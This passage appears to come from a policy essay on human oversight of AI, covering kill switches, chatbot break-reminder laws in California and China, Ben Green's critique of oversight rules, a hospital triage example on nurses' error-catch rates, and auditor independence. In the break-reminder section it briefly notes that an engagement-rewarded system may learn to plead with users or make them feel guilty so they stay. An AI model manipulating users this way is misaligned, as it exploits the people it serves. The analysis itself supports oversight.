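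CSET asks officials to identify the source of an incident, the least disruptive measure that would stop it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it has worked. This is hard to do during an attack, so a government could prepare by keeping an up-to-date list of contacts at the big cloud and network companies and rehearsing with them. Without that preparation, hurried officials would probably choose the broadest measure, because it requires them to know the least.

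A hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its triage adviser may run on one company's software, which calls a second company's model on a third company's computers. Any of the three companies could stop the adviser, but the hospital may have a contract with only one. According to TechTarget, some companies are writing provisions such as kill switches into their contracts with AI vendors. A hospital could use such a clause to get its own switch and a promise that the vendor will give notice before stopping the adviser, without waiting for legislation.

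### Reminders to take a break

Some laws try to get people to take breaks from AI, which resembles periodic disengagement. They mostly concern chatbots that act as friends or companions. Under California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 (2025), an operator that knows a user is a minor must remind the user at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

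China's rules on AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would have required these services to remind users, adults as well as children, to pause after two hours of continuous use. Services offering emotional companionship would also have had to provide an easy way to leave. If a user asked to leave by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service would have had to stop promptly and could not try to keep the user from leaving.

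A reminder helps people who have lost track of time, but they can dismiss it and carry on, and they may learn to ignore one that appears regularly. A rule requiring an easy exit helps people who have already decided to leave, and it matters most when a developer has rewarded the system for keeping people engaged, because the system may then learn to plead with users or make them feel guilty.

Neither measure does much to preserve skill. The Californian law excludes software used only for purposes such as customer service or a business's own operations, so it would not cover a triage adviser. Even if it did, a reminder every three hours would make little sense in a busy emergency department. A useful rule for advisers would require employers to schedule unaided work, but the evidence for doing so frequently is still too weak to make it compulsory.

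### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to supervise algorithms used by governments. He argues that people mostly cannot do this supervision. In his view, the policies therefore give false reassurance that someone will catch the mistakes, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial systems. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person supervising.

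Suppose, for example, that nurses working alone choose the wrong level for 8% of patients, and would be wrong for 10% if they accepted every recommendation from a new adviser. The vendor says that nurses will catch half of the adviser's errors, which would cut the rate to 5%, so the hospital buys it. In practice they catch only a tenth, and the rate is 9%. (This ignores correct recommendations that nurses wrongly reject.) The hospital bought the adviser because it expected nurses to correct enough errors, but care got worse even though every nurse could override it.

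Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak protection, as Skitka's training experiment showed. A provider might train users, add a stop button and document both, while users still accepted nearly all of the AI's advice.

But a law can demand evidence that supervision works. Article 14 already uses the word "effectively", and the provider's technical documents must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. Regulators could insist that this assessment report how many errors real users catch. Green would similarly require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and then get public approval before adopting it. So he objects to rules that assume supervision works. A rule requiring the hospital in the example to measure the nurses' catch rate first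 would have stopped the purchase.

Such a rule need not ban every system that people supervise badly. If the adviser had been wrong about only 4% of patients, its error rate would have been lower than the nurses' 8% even if they never corrected it. A sensible rule would require a system to be good enough with the supervision people actually give it. An override would still be useful in a rare disaster, and for a nurse who is responsible for the result.

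A small test would not provide enough evidence. If a group of nurses catches 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 30% to 70%. If they catch 100 of 200, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%. A small hospital could not easily run a test that large, so the vendor might pool results from many hospitals. But a pooled result could hide a department where nurses have 90 seconds per patient and catch almost nothing, so each hospital would still need some checks of its own.

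Whoever pays for the test may influence it. California's advisers saw this problem with companies that audit AI developers. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The advisers suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself. A regulator could do the same for tests of human oversight. It could also run some of them unannounced, because nurses who know that this week's recommendations include planted errors will check more carefully than they normally do.
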